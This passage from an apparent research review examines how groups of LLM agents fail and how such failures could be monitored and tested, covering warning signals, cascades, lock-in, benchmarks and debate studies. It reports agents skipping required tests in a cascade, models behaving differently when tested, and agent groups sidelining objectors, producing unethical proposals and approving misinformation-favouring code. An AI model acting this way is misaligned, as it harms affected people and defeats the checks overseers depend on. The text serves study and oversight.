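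The shocks in the conformity model come from the agents' own random choices, which gives m a variance of about (1 − m²)/(Nλ) for N agents. The typical fluctuation therefore grows from about one agent to about four. Most of this growth would happen without any slowing down, because a less united group produces larger shocks, so autocorrelation is the cleaner signal.

The slowdown also comes late, with more than half of it happening in the last fifth of the distance to the tipping point. At h = −0.2, the group has covered more than 80% of that distance, yet its recovery speed is still 0.52.

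### When the signal fails

Slower recovery gives a warning only if the group drifts gradually towards the tipping point. The 35 stubborn agents that De Marzo and colleagues added to a group of 50 arrived all at once, and recovery would have looked normal until then. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets, similarly argues that if a shock sets off the collapse, there is no gradual approach, so the theory predicts no slowdown.

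Random fluctuations can also tip a group early. At h = −0.25, the tipping point is at about 40 agents running the tests, only five fewer than in the stable state. Since the number typically fluctuates by four, the group will probably tip long before its recovery speed reaches zero. In a group of 5,000, recovery speed would get much closer to zero before the group tipped, because fluctuations are relatively smaller in large groups.

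Many runs are too short to measure a trend. Jamshidi's quiz groups, for example, ran for only five rounds. An estimate of an autocorrelation of 0.41 from 20 observations is typically off by about 0.2, so it is hard to tell 0.41 from 0.76. With 100 observations the error falls to about 0.09, but a monitor needs several such estimates to detect a rise.

Even a clear rise in variance or autocorrelation may be a false alarm. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so any collapse was due to chance and there was no approaching tipping point to detect. Yet variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise just before collapse in the 266 collapsed runs they examined than in runs of the same model in general. This is because a population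 crosses the threshold through a streak of bad luck, which produces unusual values that resemble each other.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that when these alarms were raised, each population was still more likely to recover than to die out, so the alarms shouldn't count as correct even though the populations did collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that a large excursion raises the variance even if the population then recovers.

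Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined. But selecting known collapses weakens this kind of evidence, because it doesn't show how often the same pattern appears when no collapse follows. In the cryptocurrency study, variance rose before every collapse but also throughout ordinary trading. The review *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) concludes that some sudden shifts occur without the system slowing down, and that slowing down does not always lead to a sudden shift.

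The absence of a warning signal does not show that a group is safe either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in a system with many variables, the stable ones can mask the growing fluctuations of the one about to become unstable. For this reason, a monitor that averages the agents' disagreement across all topics could miss a problem with the tests.

AI researchers have two advantages over ecologists. They can run the same group hundreds of times and keep the runs that end well along with those that fail, which Boettiger and Hastings recommend as the way to avoid the bias. They can also copy a running group, change a few answers in the copy and time its recovery. Scheffer and colleagues call recovery after a deliberate disturbance the most direct measure, but consider it impractical for most natural systems.

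### Tests on language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether slowing down predicts the collapse of a particular group of LLM agents. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) proposes variance and autocorrelation of the disagreement between agents as warnings of a breakdown in coordination, but its argument is mathematical. De Marzo and colleagues came close to such a test. They added stubborn agents step by step until groups flipped, but they reported the average opinion at each step and not its fluctuations.

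*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. The researchers simulated communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in factories, traded gifts, attacked each other and dropped out if their resources ran out. In some communities, prompts suppressed one value, such as benevolence, in half of the agents. The researchers estimated the gap between the stable population and the size below which a community tends to collapse, and compared this gap with the day-to-day autocorrelation.

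| Value suppressed in half of the agents | Gap to the tipping point, in agents | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The four values fall in the order the theory predicts, with higher autocorrelation where the gap is smaller. But three of them are very close together, and some of the correlation may come from communities growing or shrinking towards their stable size, since they started with 3 to 33 agents. The researchers also calculated autocorrelation only from runs that did not collapse. The result suggests that the measure can rank fragile and sturdy set-ups, but not that it can warn of a collapse during a run.

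A group's fluctuations can peak even where there is no collective tipping point, which is a reason for caution in treating such a peak as a warning. In an experiment reported in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026), agents on a grid saw the "yes" or "no" of their four neighbours and chose their own answer. De Nobili varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. With all three models tested, the group's fluctuations peaked at a certain temperature, as they would near a tipping point, but the agents' own preference for one of the words far outweighed the influence of their neighbours. With Phi-4-mini, the peak even grew with the size of the grid roughly as physicists expect at a true transition, although the agents barely influenced each other.

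### Hidden thresholds

Slowing down can only be measured if the agents' behaviour visibly fluctuates. In another family of models, nothing visible happens until the failure begins. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described groups in which each person joins in once a certain number of others have. In 1989, the economist Timur Kuran used such thresholds to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People hide their opposition while it seems rare and dangerous, so a government can look secure even when many people would join a revolt.

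Applied to AI, the model describes agents that would misbehave if enough others did. Suppose 15 of 100 agents would like to skip the tests, and the other 85 would never skip them. All 100 run the tests for seven rounds, and then one of the 15 skips them in round 8. Of the remaining 14, two need to see only one agent skip before they do the same, four need to see two or three, five need to see four to seven, two need to see nine to eleven, and the last needs to see 13. The number of agents skipping then rises from 1 to 3, 7, 12, 14 and 15 over the next five rounds.

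Before round 8, the monitor records zero skipped tests and no fluctuations. It would record the same if the two most easily led agents needed to see two skipped tests, instead of one, before skipping their own, in which case no other agent would copy the first skipped test. A record of perfect behaviour therefore doesn't show whether one bad example would make the group fail.

The time available for a response depends on how different the agents are and how quickly they learn about each other. If all 14 followers had a threshold of one, as copies of the same agent might, they would all skip the tests in round 9. If the agents saw each other's behaviour only once a day, the cascade would take days. Fast, complete information helps agents coordinate, but it also shortens the warning unless the monitor gets the same information as quickly and reacts to the first case.

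It is unclear how well the mathematical model fits real agents. Researchers have found single AI models behaving differently when a situation looks like a test, but there is no good evidence that agents hide a preference until they see others act on it. The mathematics doesn't require hidden preferences, though, because an agent that merely copies other agents also has a threshold.

### Questioning agents one at a time

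Researchers can measure an agent's threshold, which doesn't show in its normal behaviour, by asking what it would do if a given number of others had already acted. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* for agents that decide whether to share a political post. They told a small model, Mistral 7B, how many accounts it followed and how many of these had shared the post, and asked for a yes or no. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate the probability of a yes.

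An agent's likelihood of sharing a post depended on the number of its contacts who had shared it, as well as the fraction. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time if 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, if 20 of 100 had. Baumann and Starnini fed these probabilities into a mathematical model of cascades and compared its predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents. The predictions were largely right, including the share of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread widely.

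One post claimed that everybody should have the right to own a gun. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. On a network where most agents had few contacts, it was also the only post whose spread jumped, from 1.6% initial sharers to 73% of all agents. When the researchers ignored the number of contacts, they wrongly predicted no jump for this post and overestimated how easily the others would spread.

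This method gives a warning before any agent has misbehaved, which watching the group can't do. It needs more than two million questions per post, although a team of three agents would need far fewer. It also worked under favourable conditions. The agents had no memory, and the test questions were the same as those in the simulation, so an agent couldn't behave differently when tested. Real agents have long histories, and one that hides a preference at work may also hide it from a questioner.

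The wording of the choice matters too. De Nobili also tested Mistral 7B and found that neighbours had little influence on its choice between two bare words, but Baumann and Starnini found that contacts strongly influenced what it shared. A firm that wants to know whether its testing agent would follow the others in skipping tests should therefore ask it about skipping tests, and describe the situation as the agent would meet it at work.

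### After lock-in

Once a group has settled on the wrong answer, the usual measures return to normal. Suppose the firm removes the complaints from the channel after the 50 agents have switched to skipping the tests, and h goes back to 0.1. The group stays where it is, because the agents now follow the new majority. The conformity model gives these figures for the three stages:

| Stage | Majority | Typical fluctuation | Recovery speed |
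|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (h = 0.1) | 49 of 50 run the tests | 0.9 agents | 0.89 |
| Close to tipping (h = −0.25) | 45 of 50 run the tests | 4 agents | 0.28 |
| Locked in (h = 0.1) | 48 of 50 skip the tests | 1.5 agents | 0.73 |

A dashboard that tracks agreement and stability would show trouble in the middle row and health in the other two. The locked group resists disturbance well, and the firm would have to raise h above 0.27 to free it. As h approached that value, the group would recover from disturbances more slowly and fluctuate more. A monitor that treats these changes as danger signs would raise an alarm just as the group was about to leave the locked state.

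De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents in a locked group would still pass standard safety evaluations, because each behaves well when questioned alone. Comparing how agents behave alone and in the group is more useful. In the example, an agent usually runs the tests when it sees an even split, but nearly always skips them when it sees its colleagues' actual choices. If agents lean towards one choice alone but the group firmly favors the other, conformity is probably keeping the group there.

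The comparison doesn't show which side is right, and it finds nothing if the agents share the same mistaken leaning.

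## Tests that look for conflicts before deployment

A firm can look for conflicts before its agents start work, though any one method will miss some. It can compare the agents' goals, pair each agent with unfamiliar partners, plant errors and follow them through the group, or check the design against a list of known hazards.

### Comparing goals

The cheapest test needs no running agents. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, adapted a measure of controversy among people to groups that may include both people and AI systems. They divide a situation into problem areas and allow each agent one goal per area. Whoever uses the measure then has to supply two kinds of number, both between 0 and 1. The conflict c_ij is the probability that the goals of agents i and j are incompatible, and the weight w_i is how much agent i cares about the area. For n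 agents, the misalignment in one area is

M = [2/(n(n − 1))] × Σ c_ij √(w_i w_j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of agents. M is therefore the average conflict between two agents, scaled down if they don't care much. The overall score is the average of M over all problem areas.

Kierans and colleagues work through an example with a shop, its customer and a program that recommends products. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases (weight 0.6), the shop wants to clear its stock (0.7), and the recommender tries to make each order as large as possible (1.0). The conflict is 0.5 between customer and shop, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between shop and recommender. The three pairs contribute 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25, which average to an M of 0.42. In groceries, where every conflict is only 0.1, M is 0.09, and the overall score is 0.26. The higher score for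 household goods agrees with common sense, but the researchers chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Averaging can also hide a serious clash. In their second case, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the two may disagree about how to avoid eight kinds of traffic event. If they disagreed completely about all eight, the formula would give 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian but only 0.21 overall, because the pedestrian cares little about red lights or the car's speed. Adding agents can hide a clash in the same way. Suppose the coder's Friday deadline and the tester's ban on known defects conflict completely, both agents care fully, and the publisher conflicts with neither. The score is 0.33. If the firm adds seven agents that conflict with nobody, the score falls to 0.02, although the original clash is as bad as before. Looking at the worst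 pairs would be better than looking at the average.

By definition, two agents with the same goal have a conflict score of zero. Huang and colleagues put agents in a queue for one graphics processor, and each had the goal of finishing its own job cheaply. If the goal is written that way, the agents score zero even though they are competing for the processor. The measure also can't detect conflicting beliefs. If all three agents in the invented release have the goal "publish when ready", they score zero, even if each means something different by "ready".

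The main weakness is that somebody has to know the agents' goals, and Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn them. Reading an agent's instructions is easy, but the agent may act on something else. The most common inter-agent fault that Cemri and colleagues found was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Asking the agent is not much more reliable. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 guidance for organisations that an agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. They recommend exercises in which testers give agents contradictory goals. The firm could simulate a defect on Thursday and see whether the coder waits, whether the tester gives way, and what the publisher does in the meantime.

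### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that always work together can develop conventions that other agents don't share, and a test of the usual team won't reveal them. To detect them, researchers use cross-play. They build several teams separately, swap their members and compare the mixed teams' results with those of the original teams.

The idea comes from research on agents that learn by trial and error. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers score 1 point and the tenth scores 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and always score 1. Agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. With an unfamiliar partner,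 the 0.9 lever is the best choice because it is the only one that stands out.

The researchers then tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only short hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained with a strong learning method scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but about 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Each pair had developed its own code, in which a colour hint might mean "discard your oldest card". Other-Play is a training method that shuffles the colours differently for each player, so a code that depends on a particular colour no longer works. It raised the score with agents from other runs to about 15, or about 22 when combined with an extra training task. The usual evaluation, which pairs agents with their training partners, would have missed these differences because those scores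 barely changed.

*The Collaboration Gap*, the 2025 maze study, applies a similar test to 32 language models, working alone, with copies of themselves and with other models. Many that solved mazes well alone did much worse in a pair, and some small models failed almost completely with certain partners. Private codes are an unlikely explanation, since the models had no shared history in which to develop them and even copies of the same model had trouble. The results are better evidence that language models are bad at establishing a common understanding.

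Conventions are more likely in a team that has shared a status file for months. The firm could replace its tester with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier releases. If the work then fails, the old team relied on something that nobody wrote down. The firm would learn nothing from the swap if the fresh copy quickly adopted the same bad habit from the file, or if every team had picked up the same one. Cross-play is also relevant to firms that don't plan to change their agents. A new prompt or tool effectively creates a different agent, as Reid and colleagues point out, so most firms will swap partners sooner or later without meaning to.

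### Planting faults

A drop in cross-play shows that a team has a problem but not where it arises. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants a known item in one place and tracks it from agent to agent. Its 900 tasks cover software engineering, data engineering, and deploying and running software. Each task has two to six agents, and nearly all test a single risk.

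To test whether an agent keeps to a constraint under pressure, the researchers write a rule into its instructions and have other agents invite it to break the rule, mildly at first and then more strongly. The score is the share of the agent's turns that break the rule. Partial compliance counts as a violation, as when one agent kept the required interval between saves of a system's state but dropped the guarantee that the rule was there to protect.

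Mazumder and colleagues track a false belief by giving one agent a false claim and measuring the share of later responses that treat it as true. In one task, the claim was that two services communicate over port 8080. Another agent asked whether traffic on that port went in both directions, so that it could write the firewall rules. The researchers count this response as adopting the claim because the agent's plan depends on it, although one of the two people who labelled the response read the question as doubt.

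A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges the responses in both kinds of task. The researchers test for the remaining two risks with only a text search. For lost information, they give the first agent an identifying code and measure how far the code travels. If there are four steps after the first agent and the code reaches the third, the score is 75%. For leaks, they give the agents private codes in one job and search for those codes in the output of the next.

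| Model | Turns that break the rule | Responses that accept the false claim | Distance the code travels | Private codes leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 3.4% | 17.7% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 22.0% | 84.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9% | 20.7% | 94.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.1% | 40.3% | 62.6% | 4.9% |

False claims were a much bigger problem than broken rules for every model. No model was best at everything, but some of the differences may be due to chance. The models didn't differ reliably in how much they leaked, and only Llama was clearly worse than the others at resisting false claims. All four are fairly weak, ranking between 113th and 283rd on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, so the table is little evidence of how the strongest agents would perform.

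How far the code spread depended about as much on how the agents were connected as on which model they used. The next table averages the published results of the four models.

| Layout | Distance the code travels | Responses that accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 76% | 29% |
| Tree, in which agents pass work on to several others | 73% | 23% |
| Converging, in which several agents report to one | 54% | 16% |
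| Every agent connected to every other | 100% | 32% |
| Other networks, such as those with loops | 95% | 26% |

Information was most likely to disappear where several agents reported to one. In one task, an agent passed on a rule, labelled critical, that all software packages had to come from an approved private source. The agent that merged this message with another wrote a complete deployment plan that left the rule out. The code failed to reach the end in 90 of the 180 converging runs. The merging agent dropped it in 47 of these, and in another 21 the first agent never mentioned it to anyone. A publisher that combines reports from a coder and a tester is in the same position as the merging agent, and checking that its plan is complete and valid might not reveal the omission.

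The converging layout also spread the fewest false claims with all four models, although layout had a statistically clear effect on false claims only for Llama. An agent that omits what only one colleague reports may omit mistakes as well as warnings, so connecting all the agents to preserve warnings might also help mistakes spread.

The layout results need some caution. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular layout, so they compared the layouts on different tasks, though they balanced the tasks for subject and difficulty. An agent could also obey a rule without repeating its code, and the test would then count a harmless loss. The perfect score for fully connected groups is also suspicious. The researchers measure distance in steps from the agents that receive no messages, but a fully connected group has none, so it isn't clear what distance means there.

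They validated the benchmark in several ways. One was to strengthen the planted faults in three steps, in separate runs with Llama, and check whether the scores changed accordingly. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that accepted them rose from 40% to 60% and then 81%. The other three scores also moved in the expected direction, though the increase in leaks could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the tests respond to what they are supposed to measure.

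The evidence for the judge is weaker. Two people labelled 120 responses and agreed on 87.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.74. The researchers also compared human labels with those of two language models, GPT 4.1 mini (0.69) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (0.60), but they don't report such a comparison for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which produced the scores in the tables.

Mazumder and colleagues don't report whether teams with worse scores fail more often at their actual tasks, which is the biggest gap. Because they plant the faults, their results show how far an error would spread but not how often one would arise. They also don't test whether agents keep a false belief after someone corrects them, which matters most for mutually sustained failure. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in conformity benchmarks, which measure how easily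 an agent switches to a wrong answer but not how firmly it then holds it.

### Going through the design

In a structured hazard analysis, people ask what could go wrong in a design, what would cause it and how they would find out. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two frameworks for analysing groups of agents this way. Its 2025 guidance covers agents that a single organisation controls. Its 2026 report, commissioned by the Australian government, also covers agents that belong to different organisations or interact on the open internet.

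The 2025 framework starts from six ways a group can fail: cascading errors, communication failures, shared blind spots, conformity, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicting incentives. Reid and colleagues match these to common types of system. Conformity, for example, is a greater danger among agents that solve a problem together as equals than among specialist agents that take orders from a coordinator. An organisation can then concentrate its tests on the failures its own system is prone to.

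They illustrate this with an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, another agent rearranges the factory, and a third books a fleet of trucks. Analysts would test the forecasting agent on many styles of chart to find such a weakness in advance. They would also plant the wrong number in a simulation, add up the cost, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its source.

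Reid and colleagues want organisations to test in four stages: simple simulations, an isolated but realistic copy of the working environment, a small pilot in the real world, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage can cause more harm than the one before, so an organisation should move on only if the results agree with what it has already learned, and treat any discrepancy as a reason to stop and investigate.

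Each stage of testing can miss failures for different reasons. Simulations easily miss rare ones. If a release goes wrong once in 100 runs, 50 simulated releases have a 60% chance of showing no failure, and 300 still have a 5% chance. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in practice, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. This is sensible, but the size of the factor is a matter of judgement, and if the simulation showed no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. In pilots, the people supervising the agents may quietly fix coordination problems that will reappear when the supervision ends.

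The 2026 report links each failure to the conditions that make it likely, so people can sometimes find a hazard without running the system. One such condition is agents passing work to each other in free text. In another invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary, but the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields for airport and class would make the booking agent ask for the missing details.

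Reid and colleagues trace false consensus to conformity and to shared mistakes among agents built on the same model. An organisation that trusts a vote among its agents has to guard against both. The report recommends mixing models and prompts to counter shared mistakes. To counter conformity, it recommends having agents answer before they see the other answers, varying the order in which they speak, and shortening the record of the discussion. It also suggests adding an agent that argues the opposite case.

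These measures address different problems. Hiding the other votes removes the majority's influence for that round but doesn't correct a shared blind spot. Mixed models may share fewer blind spots, but they can still conform. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several developers spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

No trial appears to have shown that either framework reduces failures. The 2025 guidance is deliberately limited to identifying and analysing risks, so it could only help if someone then chose a suitable remedy. Experiments support some of the individual controls in the 2026 report, but they don't show that organisations that go through the whole analysis do better than those that don't. Such an analysis could even do harm if a firm takes a clean result as permission to deploy. Reid and colleagues warn of this and ask organisations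 to consider what would happen if their tests had missed the failure that matters.

### Histories, partners and scale

A test that produces a conflict proves that the conflict is possible, and the firm can then address it. The absence of conflict in a test is much weaker evidence that the agents won't conflict after deployment, because they will later work under conditions that the test didn't include.

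Agents in tests have less history than deployed agents. An agent's decisions depend on everything in its memory, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents may behave completely differently after several rounds. The tasks in AgentCollabBench last between two and 40 turns, but a tester agent would need many releases to develop the habit of skipping the full tests because the status file has always been right. The firm could start some of its tests from copies of real histories, but only after it has collected some.

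The partners may also change even if the firm does nothing. The publisher's email might go to customers who let their own agents read it and install the program. Reid and colleagues caution that a system built to deal with people then includes agents that the organisation does not control and has not tested.

A multi-agent system can fail at full scale in a way that no smaller test would show. For example, Qiu and colleagues derived that a coordinating agent and its workers reach lock-in once the number of workers times the two trust weights exceeds 1. With both weights at 0.3, ten workers give a product of 0.9, and the agents' beliefs converge on the truth. With twelve workers the product is 1.08, and at least one agent's belief never converges on the truth. A pilot with ten workers would therefore not reveal the failure, however long it ran.

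## Experiments on whether groups of agents correct their own errors

If a conflict gets past the tests, the agents have the first chance to catch it. Researchers have recently studied whether they do in four settings: debates about exam-style questions, a simulated kitchen, AI "organizations" that do consulting and programming, and meeting scheduling. In all four, groups sometimes failed even though an agent had noticed the problem or had the facts that would have revealed it.

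### Mistakes in debates that end well

The largest collection of debates, 7,300 in total, comes from Pitre and colleagues' *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three, five or seven agents answered questions on medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge or programming. The agents ran on publicly downloadable models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In the first round, each agent answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, each saw the others' previous answers, confidence and explanations before answering again. A standard debate ended when the agents agreed. If they hadn't agreed after five rounds, a moderator picked an answer.

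Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues classified the errors in these debates and in 500 multi-round debates that ended with the right answer. The comparison between the two groups excludes programming tasks, which reduces the number of failed debates to 2,277.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
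| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means that agents agree without independently checking the answer. Persistent wrong framing means that they keep a mistaken reading of the question after a correction or a competing reading has appeared. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and the average was 2.4 errors per debate. A monitor that raised an alarm at every error would therefore raise one in about nine out of ten successful debates.

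Language models did most of the labelling, mainly GPT-5.4-nano with help from GPT-4.1-mini. To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels matched the agreed human ones well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.91 for the six broad types of error and 0.84 for the specific ones. The check didn't cover successful debates, which the model labelled using a different prompt. The model was told when a debate had failed, but not when one had succeeded. The prompt for successful debates seems to pick up more minor faults, since the model found poor communication in 35% of successes, compared with 18% of failures. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps. For the same reason, there could be a real difference in faulty reasoning even though the measured rates were equal.

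Some of the large gaps also result partly from how the labels are defined. One label in the recovery category applies when agents fail to turn a disagreement into a correct final answer, which can't happen in a debate that ends correctly. Likewise, a group that reaches the right answer has usually abandoned any wrong framing. The difference between 60% and 8% is good evidence of what a failed debate looks like afterwards, but weaker evidence that anyone could tell halfway through whether a debate will fail. Pitre and colleagues tested that separately with early-warning models.

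### Wrong majorities and correct minorities

A standard debate continues past the first round only if the agents disagree, so in a longer debate all of them can see that somebody is wrong. About 82% of the debates that ended after one round produced the right answer, compared with 46% of the longer ones. Hard questions probably cause both the disagreement and the errors, but disagreement is still a useful early sign that the final answer may be wrong.

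New errors peaked in round 2, just after the agents first saw each other's answers. Errors in round 1 were more often individual ones, such as misreading the question. In round 2, faulty reasoning became less common and premature consensus more common. In later rounds, the typical error was failing to correct an earlier one. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because agents can't agree prematurely before they have seen other answers. Still, it suggests that the first exchange is a good time to check the evidence, before agents start agreeing because others do.

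The discussion also made the agents' confidence less informative. Average confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89 in debates that ended wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93 in those that ended right. This suggests that first-round confidence averaged about 79 in the debates that later failed and 88 in the others. A monitor that checked only the last round would therefore find a gap of 4 points instead of about 9.

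The first majority was wrong in 61% of the debates outside programming, but about a third of these groups still reached the right answer. When the first majority was right, the group ended with a wrong answer only 9% of the time. The debates corrected a wrong majority nearly six times as often as they overturned a right one, and the share of right answers rose from 39% to 56%. These results are more favourable to debate than those Pitre and colleagues emphasise.

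The medical questions inflate this recovery rate, though. On those questions, 93% of first-round majorities were apparently wrong, but final accuracy was around 60%, so many first-round answers may have been missing or in the wrong format. Without the medical questions, only about a quarter of the wrong majorities recovered. On ethics questions, debate spoiled a correct majority (12% of debates) more often than it corrected a wrong one (3%).

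When only a minority of agents start with the right answer, they usually fail to persuade the majority. Each percentage below is a share of all debates with the same number of agents.

| Agents | Correct minority prevails | Correct minority loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

Correct minorities prevailed about 41% of the time in groups of three but only 12% in groups of seven. The conformity model would predict something like this, because a lone dissenter among seven faces a larger majority than one among three. The larger groups also included additional models, so size may not be the only cause.

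These figures also put a rough limit on what better treatment of dissenters could achieve. In about a third of the failed debates, at least one agent had the right answer in the first round. In the rest, the agents could see that they disagreed, but none had yet given the right answer. Listening to the minority would not have been enough in those debates, because someone would still have had to find new evidence or think of a new answer.

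### More evidence or more agents

New evidence made the largest difference in the debates. Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions. Two of the datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, contain questions that require facts from several texts. Letting the agents retrieve relevant texts reduced the failure rate on these questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Premature consensus and wrong framing also became less common.

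Increasing the team from three to seven agents, by contrast, had no significant effect on failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often overrode a correct minority and more often failed to recover after an agent answered "unknown". A supervisor who guided the discussion reduced switching between answers but not failures. Assigning roles, such as skeptic or verifier, had no detectable effect.

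An agent that can look up the facts is more likely to be right from the beginning, even when it works alone. The retrieval result therefore doesn't show that evidence makes groups good at correcting themselves, because the experiment doesn't separate better correction from better initial answers. The result does suggest that, in the invented release, letting the tester look up which version the tests covered would probably help the firm more than adding two testers that read the same status file.

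### Objections that the group leaves out

In the debates, every agent sees every answer, but many working groups let agents choose whom to write to, so an objection can disappear without anyone arguing against it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing groups with single agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

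In ten of their twelve tasks, a consultancy has to write a business proposal for a client whose most profitable course would harm people. Each of these ten is based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants to earn more from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers include poor households and minorities who often pay late fees. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern email each other about the request, and a communication director writes the proposal. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to simulate their discussion.

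A panel of language models scored how ethical each proposal was, from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on average than groups' proposals. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the task more often and refusals score high, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know the source of a proposal also favored the single agents, giving their proposals 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the groups'. They rated only 74 proposals, with one rater for each, so their ratings are only a rough check on the scoring models.

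The groups scored higher on business goals. A firm that judges its agents by commercial results alone would therefore see an improvement.

In the bank task, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed clear fees and financial education instead. One group planned to look for customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the group kept the targeting and added a documentation programme that would help the bank defend itself against regulators.

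In other cases, objections had even less effect. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns by email, but agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, ignored these concerns and carried on. They then left the objectors out of later emails. Agents that refused to take part were also left out. The director therefore received material mostly from agents that were willing to continue, and the group looked more united than it was. This arrangement also sustains itself, because each message between the remaining agents gives the others more to work on and no reason to stop.

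The debates provide weak statistical evidence of a similar loop. Agents ignored a later correction in 16.5% of debates that had reached a premature consensus, about 1.6 times as often as at the same stage of debates without one. Premature consensus was also 1.2 times as likely after an ignored correction. Pitre and colleagues caution that these associations don't show that one error causes the other. A confusing question could produce both.

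Shen and colleagues base their explanation on reading transcripts and don't count the objections or the omitted recipients, so how often groups exclude objectors is unknown. They also found that the gap between single agents and groups depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores in the consultancy shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups running Claude Sonnet 4 again did worse than single agents, while GPT-4.1 scored low both alone and in groups. The experiments therefore show that agents that behave well alone can behave badly as a group, but not that they generally do.

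### Problems that no agent sees whole

A group can also fail because each agent has seen only part of the problem. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, a manager agent split a job into tickets, and coding agents did the work and approved each other's results. One job was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views while keeping misinformation below 5%. In one run, the group's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but its code ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false. Its recommendations contained 88% misinformation, compared with 20% in a single agent's attempt.

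Shen and colleagues explain that different agents wrote the documentation and the code without seeing each other's work. But all coding agents had access to the shared files, so any of them could have found the contradiction by reading both. A reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In another run, a coding agent wrote an evaluation script that favoured misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had itself written a more balanced ranking method, yet it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket, roughly as the tester in the invented release does. The gap between groups and single agents on the news task was as large with Opus 4.5 as with Opus 4.1, so the improvement seen in the consultancy didn't carry over to this task.

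In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule half-hour meetings between a professor and one to seven students or teaching assistants, a task with no ethical dilemma. Each agent saw only the calendar of the person it worked for, though one agent with all the calendars could have solved the task. In some runs, all agents used GPT-5.4, and in others one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers repeated each set-up ten times.

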